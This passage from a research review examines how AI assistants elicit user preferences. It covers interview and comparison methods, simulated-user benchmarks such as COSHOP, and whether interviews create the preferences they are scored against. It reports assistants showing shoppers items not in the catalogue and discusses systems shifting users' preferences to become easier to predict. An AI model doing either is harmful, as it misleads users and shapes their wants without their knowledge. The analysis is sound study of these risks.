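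Among the three conditions where GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison. This fits the GATE results on articles, where open-ended questions beat labelled examples. OPEN's Bayesian predictor cannot use free text, so the study could not pair it with open-ended questions. The best condition therefore differs from the open-ended one in both its questions and its predictor, and its lead does not show that comparisons are better questions. The results show more clearly that GPT-4 made poor use of a list of choices.

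The form of the test may also have helped OPEN. Its users spent five minutes choosing between pairs of articles and then did the same kind of task in the test, so the same considerations would probably come to mind. Users in an open-ended conversation might think of different ones.

The study didn't test prompts that people wrote themselves, so it doesn't show whether OPEN does better than a short paragraph. OPEN's weights did, however, predict people's choices better than their own rankings of the ten topics did. The groups were also small, so some of the narrower gaps could be due to chance.

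Participants found all the methods about equally demanding. Some complained that the open-ended interviewer repeated itself, and one said it behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Before seeing the test articles, people who answered GPT-4's comparisons felt that these had covered their interests well, but they gave much lower ratings afterwards.

OPEN is also limited by its fixed list of topics. For the tennis player who wants a news filter, it could learn a weight for sport, but not that the player is interested in tennis and not basketball.

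Another way to improve a system like OPEN is to give it better starting weights. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to guess a person's trade-offs, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They turned these guesses into starting weights for a Bayesian model, which updated them using the person's choices. They tested the method on seven datasets of real people's choices. One recorded actual journeys in London, and the other six came from surveys with hypothetical options. Before the model had data on any of a person's choices, its predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with these weights than with an uninformed start.

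On most of the datasets, however, the guesses were almost as useful when the language model had no information about the individual. Most of the benefit came from general patterns in what people tend to want in that kind of situation. A predictor can therefore score well without learning much about the user. The language model was also very overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the plausible ranges it gave for each quantity about 16-fold to make them usable.

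The same experiments support the OPEN result about predictors. A language model that read a person's past choices and predicted the next one directly was up to 18 percentage points less accurate than the Bayesian model, and never significantly better.

### Training and testing on simulated users

Real participants are slow and expensive, especially for training a model, which may require many thousands of conversations. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used simulated users to train a small language model to ask better questions. Their method involves three models:

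- The questioner, Mistral 7B, receives an everyday request, such as one for a book recommendation, and does not know who is asking.
- The roleplayer, Mixtral, answers the questions on the basis of a written persona. One persona is a Brooklyn bistro owner who loves indie music and has a cat named Monet.
- The oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and writes an ideal reply to the request.

For each combination of request and persona, the program runs ten conversations of up to three questions. It keeps the conversation after which the original questioner assigns the highest probability to the ideal reply. It then trains the questioner on the questions in that conversation and on a final reply that the questioner generated. The improved questioner runs the next round of conversations. Of the 25,500 combinations, 500 were for testing and used requests and personas that had not appeared in training.

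After two rounds of training, the model gave replies that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's on 72 per cent of the test tasks. The training had to include the final replies, because a version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

It is less clear how much the questions themselves improved. In a separate test, the original model wrote both replies, one after a conversation led by the trained questioner and one after a conversation it had led itself. The reply that followed the trained questioner's conversation was preferred only 57 per cent of the time after two rounds of training, and 50 per cent after three. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had never learned to use such conversations, so it may not have benefited from better questions. The 72 per cent reflects both better questions and better use of the answers.

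No human users took part. GPT-4 wrote the personas and the ideal replies and judged the results, so a reply could do well by matching GPT-4's prediction of what a bistro owner would want. The advantage was smaller when other models simulated the user, at 65 per cent with Mistral 7B and at most 62 per cent with Google's Gemma 7B.

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) also used simulated users in *GUIDE*, but only for testing. Their system extends OPEN to more types of question. Besides offering comparisons, it can ask which of two concerns matters more or whether the user has a firm rule, such as a limit on risk. It can also interpret free text. It chooses between questions of different types by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty about how the user would rank the available options. Its starting weights come from a survey of investors.

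The test was to recommend one of 75 investment portfolios to each of five simulated investors, including an aggressive young saver and a cautious retiree. Each investor had a hidden formula for scoring portfolios, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions according to it. The researchers measured regret, the difference in score between the investor's best portfolio and the recommended one. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90 per cent below OPEN's.

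A version of GUIDE that could only ask for comparisons started at 0.279, almost the same as the full system. So GUIDE's early lead came mainly from its survey data and its search for the concerns that mattered to each investor, and the new types of question contributed little at that stage. For two of the investors, the simpler version ended up with lower regret, because the full system's later questions sometimes made a good estimate worse. GUIDE also used a stronger language model than the researchers' implementation of OPEN, which may explain part of the gap between them. Tiwari and colleagues leave studies with human users to future work.

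### When the preference comes first

Regret only makes sense if there is a best answer. In the GUIDE test, a formula determined the best answer, and in STaR-GATE the persona did. In both tests, someone wrote down the function *f* from Li and colleagues' model before the conversation began. Doing well shows that a system can recover *f* by asking questions. This is useful to know because a system that cannot recover a clear and stable preference from a cooperative user will probably do badly with people too.

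But this kind of success is not evidence about people who lack a view. They have no *f* to recover, and the test includes no such users. It also cannot show whether an interview changes what people want, since the persona or formula stays the same whatever the interviewer asks.

One response is to build simulated users whose preferences develop during the conversation. *AcCoRD* (2026) describes a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants that includes "triggered" preferences. In its example, someone shopping for running shoes first learns about carbon-fibre plates from the assistant and then realizes that they want them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30 per cent of the time.

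Yet the simulated shopper's instructions contain the triggered preference from the start, along with a note to reveal it only if the assistant mentions the relevant feature, so the conversation reveals the preference rather than forming it. The assistant would trigger the same preference whether it praised carbon-fibre plates or warned about their price, whereas a real shopper might react differently. The simulated shopper in *Beyond expert users* (2026) likewise learns about product features during the conversation, but its target item is fixed in advance.

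Researchers could easily simulate users with no stable preference, such as the person who picks at random between science and sport, or someone whose weights depend on the topics in the latest question. They could then check whether a system detects this instability. But only evidence from real people could show how many of them answer this way, and on which subjects.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

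Even when people have clear preferences, simulated users are a good substitute only if they lead to the same conclusions as real users. Li and colleagues ran simulations alongside their human study, as *PRISM-X* (2026) did. For the article task, they gave GPT-4 short biographies, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons and learns languages. They gave it a moral theory to follow, such as Kant's, for the bread-theft task, and a precise pattern that valid addresses had to match for the email task. Each simulated user answered up to five questions, and the researchers compared how well each elicitation method did with simulated and real users.

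The methods that did better with simulated users generally also did better with people on articles and email addresses, but not on moral judgements. Li and colleagues suggest that a single persona prompt may not capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning. A person deciding whether someone may steal bread may also weigh considerations that no single theory combines, or work out a view case by case. Each subject had only a few methods to compare, so the agreement on articles and email addresses is encouraging but not strong evidence.

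Simulated users also behave differently from people in conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, with an AI agent. They compared these people with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely showed real uncertainty, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

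If simulated users in elicitation studies behave in the same way, they will make interviews look more effective than they are, because a real person may give a vague answer or forget to mention tennis. The human participants in this study were also playing customers whose goals the researchers had written, so the comparison with people leaves out anyone who is unsure what they want.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers were still deliberating 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the real ones. The simulations were least accurate for customers who decided not to buy.

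Using several models as simulated users is only a partial safeguard, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The models' average estimate of the share of people choosing a given answer was off by about 20 percentage points. All six models shared 58 per cent of the variation in their errors. STaR-GATE's success with three roleplayers is therefore weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

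Much of this shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi looked at the difference between two countries. Error may also cancel out when researchers use simulated users to compare elicitation methods. If the simulated users make every method look better by the same amount, researchers can still tell which one is best. This might explain why the GATE simulations could predict the order of the methods for articles and email addresses even if the simulated users were unrealistic in other ways. Cancellation would not help on a subject like bread theft, where the simulations failed to predict even the order.

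## What happens when users have no view before they are asked

Unlike most simulated users, real people may start with no preference at all. The GATE and OPEN studies contain some hints of this. For example, participants broke rules they had just written and ranked topics in an order that did not match their choices. But these participants may instead have had a view and described it badly, or answered carelessly. Two papers from 2026 deal with missing views more directly. One studies what people need before they can form a preference, and the other proposes giving less weight to answers that have no preference behind them.

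### A rule about email addresses

Prompts written by users slightly worsened predictions in GATE's email task, and Li and colleagues looked for a reason in the prompts themselves. One user wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted user@domain.edu. A prompt like this can make predictions worse, because a predictor that followed the rule would reject the address, while one with no information would probably accept it as ordinary.

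Perhaps the user had never thought about how addresses end, made up a rule from the endings that came to mind, and thought of another only when they saw the test case. Or perhaps they could already recognize an email address and meant .com and .co.uk as typical endings, not the only ones. They may also have been careless. The instructions before the writing task used username@cs.stanford.edu as an example and explained that "edu" was its top-level domain, so someone who had read them had little reason to rule out .edu a few minutes later.

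The researchers might have separated these explanations by showing the user the rule and the address side by side, but the study had no such step. Someone who had phrased the rule badly would have corrected it. Someone who had been careless might have caught the mistake just by rereading the paragraph. Someone with no view might just as easily have kept the rule and rejected the address, or decided differently on another day. Li and colleagues conclude that users may not understand their own preferences clearly and completely, which could mean either that the user had no view or that the user couldn't express it.

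### How well people thought they had described themselves

People who wrote a prompt rated how well it covered what mattered, from 1 to 7, before and after they saw the test cases. The average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for prompts about articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for prompts about bread theft. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people overestimate how complete their prompts are.

However, people gave the two ratings in response to different questions. The first was about how comprehensively the session had captured their preferences, and the second was about how well their answer covered the important aspects of the test examples. A reader could describe their tastes accurately and then be shown 16 popular articles that had little to do with those tastes. The change of question may therefore explain some of the drop.

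For articles, the rest of the drop could easily come from forgetting. The tennis player forgets to mention tennis, then sees a headline about it. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that applies the same idea, which interface designers call recognition over recall. A writer may not think to ask for a warmer or less deferential message, so the tool shows such qualities as controls the writer can adjust.

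It is hard to tell whether users are recognizing a preference or forming one on the spot. A writer who sees a control for warmth and turns it up may have wanted warmer messages for years, or may have got the idea from the control. *DimSteer* describes the process as both recognizing and forming preferences. Carelessness is a weaker explanation here, since people who wrote a paragraph carelessly would also have had to misjudge it when they rated it highly.

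Participants also rated how far the session had raised issues they had not considered before, which is more direct evidence about their prior views than the other ratings. They rated interviews higher on this for bread theft and email addresses than for articles, which Li and colleagues attribute to the trickier cases in those two subjects. Someone who has never considered whether it matters that the bread would otherwise go to waste can't have held a considered opinion on that point, though they may have held a principle that settles it, such as that theft is wrong only when it harms somebody. A single rating for a whole session also doesn't show which answers were new, but the ratings suggest that participants formed some of their opinions during the session.

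### Rankings that did not match choices

Handa and colleagues asked OPEN's users to rank the ten topics by importance. They converted each ranking into weights that decreased linearly or exponentially, and used those weights to predict which articles the person would choose. The rankings predicted choices poorly, and OPEN's learned weights did better.

A ranking leaves out a lot of information even when it is correct, so failing to predict people's choices from their rankings doesn't show that they don't know what they want. Suppose two readers both rank science first, sport second and food third. The first gives these topics weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the second gives them 3, 1 and 0.5. Offered a science article or an article about what athletes eat, which covers both sport and food, the first reader prefers the athlete article (1.5 + 1 = 2.5, against 2) and the second prefers the science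 article (3, against 1 + 0.5 = 1.5). No method could predict both choices from the ranking alone. A ranking by importance may also fail to show whether a reader seeks out a topic or avoids it.

Handa and colleagues reduced OPEN's own weights to a simple order, and accuracy fell there too, so part of the problem lies in the format. Some users may also have had no view on parts of the list but had to rank them anyway, for example by putting food above sport without ever having compared the two. Others may have got bored and left the lower half in its original order. Users' choices of articles were not entirely random, though, because OPEN was able to learn from them.

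Handa and colleagues suggest that user-written prompts may have the same weakness as rankings. But users can express things in a prompt that they can't in a ranking, such as that they will read anything about science but only glance at articles about food.

### Features that people cannot judge when first asked

*Beyond expert users*, by Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin, addresses this problem with the example of someone buying hiking boots for the first time. The buyer can state a size and a price but may never have heard of lug depth, which affects what terrain the boots can handle. Asking the buyer how deep the lugs should be is useless until somebody explains what lugs are.

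Their model sorts the features of a product by what a person needs before having a preference about them:

| Type of feature | What the person needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only the question | Price, size |
| Experience | Some real options to react to | Whether a film builds tension slowly |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

Saracay and colleagues take the names from economics, where they describe how buyers learn what a product is like, and use them to describe how buyers learn what they want. They also let the same feature belong to different types for different people. A tailor, for example, needs no explanation of fabrics.

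The model keeps a list, *S*ₜ, of the features on which the user has formed a preference by turn *t* of the conversation. The list starts short. An assistant can add to it in three ways:

- A clarifying question adds a search feature.
- A set of examples adds a search or an experience feature.
- An explanation adds a search or a credence feature.

Most earlier simulated users are what Saracay and colleagues call expert users, who have a complete list of preferences from the start and so can answer any question about any feature. An assistant does best with these users by asking as many questions as it can, but a real beginner would answer many of those questions with a guess or not at all.

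### Twenty-five sweater shoppers

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Seven of them called themselves very familiar with sweaters. Each person filled out an online form with questions about the same ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could type an answer, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then answered the question again.

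All 25 people asked for help at least once. Fourteen asked only for examples or only for explanations, and the other 11 asked for both. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after reading an explanation. They needed help with different features, and gender was the only one that everyone treated the same way. Requests for explanations were rare and mostly concerned shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie.

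The study gives good reason to doubt that beginners can state all their preferences on request. But the threshold was low (asking for help on one feature out of ten), and the form made asking easy. Some people who could have answered unaided may have clicked on the examples out of curiosity. The sample was also small, young and recruited by word of mouth.

The 85 and 75 per cent figures are harder to interpret. Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as formed if the person typed one after seeing the material. They did not ask again later or have anyone choose a sweater, so a lasting taste for crew necks and a guess typed to get to the next page both counted as successes. They also had no comparison group that was asked a second time without seeing the material. Since people tend to answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, some of these shoppers would probably have typed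 something without any examples.

The scoring also treated indifference inconsistently. Not caring about a feature counted as a settled preference if someone said so at the start, but not as a success if they said so after looking at examples. Yet a shopper who looks at six necklines and concludes that any of them would do has learned something about what they want. The two percentages may therefore understate how many people made up their minds and overstate how many formed a preference that would last.

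### A benchmark with users who have to learn

Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which a shopping assistant talks to simulated users who follow their model. It covers clothes, films and books, with 100 users for each. Each simulated user is based on a real customer's records, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The average clothes shopper starts with preferences on about 4 of the 37 features that apply to the target.

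After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one based on the features they have learned to care about. The pair succeed only if the user picks the target, so an assistant can find the right item and still fail because the user doesn't recognize it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 included the right item of clothing in its five recommendations 65 per cent of the time, but users picked it only 56 per cent of the time.

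When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the user's full preferences at the start, it found the target in 94.3 per cent of cases. When it had to learn them through conversation, the success rate fell to 27.6 per cent. Much of that fall occurred because five turns are too few to discuss dozens of features, even with users who have a view on each one. A better comparison for the effect of missing views is GPT-5.2's success rate, which was 57.0 per cent with users who could answer any question and 27.7 per cent with users who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

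None of the five models tested explained a technical feature without being asked, although their instructions summarized the theory. They also tended to describe items in terms of what the user had already asked for. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full ones that listed every feature, the share of preferences that users formed rose from 44 to 61 per cent, and the success rate from 36 to 46 per cent. COSHOP dates from June 2026, and later models may do better, especially if their developers train them to explain things.

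The simulated users differ from real beginners in some ways. Saracay and colleagues used purchase records to assign features to types, and treated any feature that was rare in the catalogue as needing an explanation. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, so none of them can want a book by a favorite novelist until the assistant has explained that feature.

A more basic problem is that the target is fixed. When a user forms a preference about a feature, it always matches the target, so the user in effect wants a crew neck before knowing what one is. This resembles teaching people the words for what they already want, whereas a real beginner might reach a different answer in a different conversation.

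The model also assumes that a preference never changes once it has formed. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may revise theirs, and that this assumption makes the simulated users easier to help. *Promptile* (2026) offers some evidence of revision, from 1,445 prompts written by nine experienced ChatGPT users. They often adjusted their instructions after seeing the output. One first asked for a narrative that people new to the topic could follow, and eventually asked for storytelling suited to academic settings. But a participant said they would reword a prompt even when they believed it already expressed what they wanted, so some of these revisions may have been new attempts to get the same thing.

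### Helping people form a view

If people lack a view, one response is to help them form one. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains language models to do this by rewarding them for helping simulated users discover what they want during a conversation. In three domains, the trained models got better at this and left users more satisfied, and the gains held with real users. These results show that people can benefit from such help at the time, but not whether they would want the same thing a month later.

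This approach produces preferences worth acting on only if they don't depend too much on which examples the assistant picks. A shopper who sees three crew necks and one V-neck may form a different taste from one who sees three V-necks and one crew neck. The sweater study could have tested this by showing two equally fair sets of examples to different people, then asking everyone again a week later. If both groups formed similar preferences and kept them, it would matter little whether the examples had created those preferences or revealed them.

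The assistant also has to give accurate information. In COSHOP, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed users items that were not in the catalogue in 47 per cent of conversations, and the open model gpt-oss-120b did so in 31 per cent. The simulated users responded by asking the assistant to check. A real beginner would often have no way of noticing the error, and might come to prefer a product that is not for sale.

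### Discounting answers with no view behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues designed their sorting scheme for the ratings that train language models, but the idea applies to elicitation generally. In their scheme, a person's underlying preference on an item is yes, no, or ∅ (no preference). The person's answer depends on this value and on conditions such as the question's timing and wording. A person with no preference will still give an answer, so researchers have to vary the conditions and see whether the answer changes.

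Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into four categories and recommend a treatment for each:

| Category | Typical signs | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ratings of the same item vary widely, and the content offers little to have a preference about | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The answer depends on the wording, or on which of several reasonable considerations comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
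| Measurement artifact | The rating makes no sense, such as a high mark for a reply that only repeats the question | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer stays fairly stable over time and across wordings | Use it, and preserve real disagreements between people |

One rater in their data scored the same polite reply to the same greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They class this as a non-attitude, because it is hard to imagine a preference that would produce those scores. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They class this as a constructed preference, because one could reasonably see the answer as either balanced or evasive.

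Both raters contradicted themselves, so the researchers separated the two categories mainly by judging the content. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which someone had given the same item clearly different scores. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or set tasks. This pattern partly reflects their method, because the type of content was one of their criteria. They accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings.

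Carelessness is also hard to rule out. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks still contradict themselves, and that how often they do so depends on the wording and content. This is a good argument that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, but it is weaker for the greeting, because even a conscientious rater might stop paying attention when asked to score "Hello" for the third time.

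Discounting works only if the tests can separate answers that have a view behind them from answers that don't. Asking a question twice does this poorly. Suppose half the people asked a yes-or-no question have no view and answer at random, and the other half give their usual answer 90 per cent of the time. The researchers ask everyone twice and discard anyone who changes their answer. Half of those with no view will give the same answer twice by chance and stay in. Of those with a view, 82 per cent will stay in (0.9² + 0.1²) and 18 per cent will be discarded. People with no view will then make up 38 per cent of those who remain, down from 50.

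Repeating many questions gives a better picture of each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent of a set of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. That is cheap for a company with a large team of raters, but a five-minute interview is too short for that many questions.

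It would be easier for an interviewer to let people say they are unsure, which Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. The sweater form did this, and every shopper used the option. Adding it takes almost no effort, but like a "no preference" button, it would miss people who have no view and answer anyway.

Discounting inconsistent raters' answers must also improve whatever the answers are used for. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether it leads to better-trained models, and call this an open question. Discounting could also skew the results. In one of their datasets, people who rated more consistently also judged content to be more harmful, so giving inconsistent raters less weight would make the overall judgement stricter. That would correct the judgement if the inconsistent raters had no views, but bias it if they had milder views that they applied unevenly.

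Discounting doubtful answers suits large collections of ratings better than personal assistants. A company that drops one rating still has thousands of others, but a news filter has to show or hide an article even if the reader has no view about it. If the filter ignores a doubtful answer, it can use other information, such as what most readers like, or leave the choice to the reader. Helping someone form a view takes more of their time, which makes more sense for hiking boots they will wear for years than for a headline.

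If a shopper who is unsure about necklines looks at some examples and then asks for a crew neck, Saracay and colleagues would count this as a success, but Ghafouri and colleagues would probably treat it as a constructed preference and therefore a weak signal. An assistant could use both approaches by showing the examples first and then asking about necklines again a few questions later, with different sweaters. If the shopper still wants a crew neck, the assistant has more reason to rely on the answer.

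## Whether the interview changes the answers it is scored against

Elicitation studies score their predictions against held-out judgements that users make straight after the interview. A predictor can therefore score well either because the interview revealed what the user already wanted or because it produced the preference the user then acted on. For example, a shopper who settles on crew necks while looking at an assistant's examples will probably pick a crew neck a minute later, and the study would count that as a correct prediction. Li and colleagues checked for this influence and found no sign of it, but their check could have missed one of its likelier forms. Other experiments show that questions can change people's answers, though few of them involve elicitation interviews.

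### How shaping a view raises the score

Suppose 100 readers are indifferent to science articles and would accept any given one half the time. An interviewer asks each of them whether they like reading about science. They have to answer, so 50 say yes and 50 say no. If the question has no effect on them, all 100 will still accept half of the science articles in the test, and the expected p(correct) is 0.5 whatever the predictor reports.

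Now suppose that people try to be consistent with what they said in the interview, or start to think of themselves as science readers. Those who said yes accept 80 per cent of the science articles, and those who said no accept 20 per cent. A predictor that reports 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second has an expected score of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The interview therefore seems to have revealed existing preferences, even though there were none.

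A filter that acts on the readers' new tastes will serve them well if those tastes last, but if the effect wears off by the next morning, the filter will be choosing articles on the basis of a coin toss.

### GATE's test for shifted preferences

Machine-learning researchers worry that a system may change people's behavior in ways that make it easier to predict, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. To check for this or any other influence, Li and colleagues calculated the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview and the share who said yes after writing a prompt, then plotted one against the other. The points lay near the diagonal, as they would if interviews had no effect on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the interviews did not shift people's preferences.

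This is some evidence that the interview doesn't shift most people's answers in the same direction. For example, if questions about starving children had made participants more lenient about theft, the interviewed group would have said yes more often in many of the 28 situations. The test is weaker on any single case. For articles, it compares 30 people who wrote prompts with at most 92 who were interviewed. If half of all readers would say yes to a given article, groups of that size would differ by more than 10 percentage points about a third of the time by chance.

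A more serious problem is that the test cannot detect changes that cancel out. Suppose 60 people in 100 would say yes to a case before an interview, and that 20 people then move from yes to no while another 20 move from no to yes:

| | Yes after | No after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes before** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **No before** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The share saying yes is 60 per cent both times, though 40 people have changed their minds. The test would also miss the change among the indifferent science readers. After the interview, 40 of the 50 who said they liked science and 10 of the 50 who said they didn't would say yes to a given science article, for a total of 50, the same as with no interview. Changes are especially likely to cancel out when people's own answers influence them, because those answers differ from person to person. GATE's interviewer also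 asks each person different questions.

Average ratings can stay almost the same while individual ratings change a lot. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100. Ninety people had rated two differently worded versions of a question about finding security weaknesses in an app. The average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, yet 20 of the 90 people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. The wording may not be responsible, since some of them might have been just as inconsistent if it had stayed the same.

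Li and colleagues could not count how many individuals changed their minds, because nobody in their study judged any test cases before the session. The study also had no group that judged the cases without a session. It did compare each method with asking users nothing, but this baseline was a prediction made without a transcript, and the researchers scored it against judgements that people made after their sessions. If an interview led people to act on what they had said in it, that effect would therefore have increased the interview's lead over the baseline.

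Writing a paragraph about one's preferences may also shape them, so prompt writers are not a neutral comparison group either. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reviews several experiments in which thinking or arguing about a subject strengthened people's views. In one, people who had up to five minutes to think about something became more confident and more extreme than people who had one minute. GATE's prompt writers also had up to five minutes, and they were asked for as much detail as possible. If writing and being interviewed affect people to a similar degree, the two groups would look alike even though both had changed.

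### Looking back at the transcript

Participants could reread their earlier answers while judging the test cases, and some reported doing so. Li and colleagues had told them not to follow the transcript where it went against their intuition, but could not check whether they complied. Someone who rereads their own statement that they avoid finance may turn down a finance article they would otherwise have opened. Li and colleagues accept that rereading may have affected how well the judgements matched the earlier answers.

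The instructions gave people another reason to be consistent. Before the session, participants read that the final part of the study would show how well a chatbot had learned their preferences from their responses, so they knew that the researchers would compare their judgements with what they were about to say. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed that a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

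Prompt writers read the same sentence, so it probably affected the overall scores more than the comparison between methods. Hiding the transcript during the test would remove the more obvious of the two problems with no drawback.

### When the wording changes the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to influence people's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between pairs of options, and its algorithms assume that people choose according to a particular formula. The researchers wanted to know whether they could get people to follow that formula more closely.

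Participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. One path can be better than another because it has earned more points so far, or because it reflects better play. For example, a detour to pick up a coin may earn more at first but leave the vehicle further from its destination.

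In one experiment, only the question differed between groups of nine people:

| Question | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Served as the comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | More weight on points earned so far | Small, statistically significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | More weight on good play | Slight shift, not significant |

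A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up. This wording did not shift answers significantly in that direction, but it significantly shifted them toward rewarding good play, which the researchers had not intended. An interviewer that words its questions carefully could have similar unintended effects.

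The significance tests compared individual judgements rather than people, which weakens these results because one or two unusual participants could have had a large influence. Asking about "better immediate outcomes" is also different from asking what people "prefer", so someone could sincerely answer the two questions differently without changing their mind.

A larger experiment in the same work more closely resembles an interview. All participants got the same question, but 39 of them could see how many points each path had earned, 43 could see how far each path fell short of the best possible play, and 42 saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use these numbers, but people's choices still moved significantly toward whichever quantity they were shown. An interviewer that asks whether the shop can afford to lose the bread also raises a consideration without telling the user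 to use it.

Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 15 people, who rated the harmfulness of two pairs of requests from 1 to 100. The requests in each pair had the same meaning but different wording. Ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. But only two participants (about 13 per cent) changed a score by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how so few large changes could produce an average shift of that size, so the survey adds little evidence about the effect of wording.

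The PluriHarms ratings provide better evidence. Ninety-one people each rated two requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average rating was 79.6 for the request that mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 64.7 for the one that mentioned "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Random inconsistency would not normally shift an average by 15 points. Perhaps the first request sounded more alarming, or some raters saw a real difference between the two.

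### When an earlier answer changes a later one

Experiments show that the wording of a question can affect its answer. Shaping in an elicitation study would also have to affect later answers to other questions. The most striking evidence that this can happen comes from experiments in which psychologists secretly changed people's answers.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away, and some of the statements now had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that such monitoring should be permitted. The researchers then asked people to read out these statements and explain their ratings.

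Participants noticed only 47 per cent of the reversals, even counting those who mentioned a suspicion only afterwards, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of their two. Many argued fluently for the opposite of the answer they had marked a few minutes before. This effect is known as choice blindness. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

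The effect on later decisions is less consistent. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), researchers altered people's replies to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign so that the replies placed them in the opposing camp. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and their voting intentions shifted afterwards. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same method did not change voting intentions in Argentina. Participants in that study were less confident about the altered replies than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the changes, so they probably retained some trace of their original views.

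Strandberg and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts. In their first experiment, 140 students rated 12 political statements on a tablet by marking a line from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The program moved two of the marks to the other side of the line. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person, including the two altered ones. All participants had to confirm where they stood, and half also had to explain why. Everyone rated the statements again after a few minutes and after about a week.

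Participants corrected about half of the false answers. Their attitudes shifted toward the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. But according to Strandberg and colleagues, an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a short-term change in preferences but none after a week. People may find it easier to hold on to a political position they have argued for than to a slight liking for a face.

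*Depolarizing American voters*, a later study, gives one possible explanation, which is that people treat their own survey responses as behavior and infer their views from them. If so, even answers that aren't false can have an effect. The science readers who said yes more or less at random could later take that yes as evidence of their tastes.

An honest interviewer does not reverse people's answers, so these experiments probably exaggerate the danger. But language models do misread people, as GPT-4o may have done with the answer about periods in email addresses, and an interviewer that based its next question on such a mistake would accidentally give the user false feedback. The effect of giving reasons may matter more. One of GATE's sample questions is which hobbies people enjoy and why those hobbies captivate them, so someone who named a hobby just to have something to say would then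 have to justify it.

### Accepting what a system recommends

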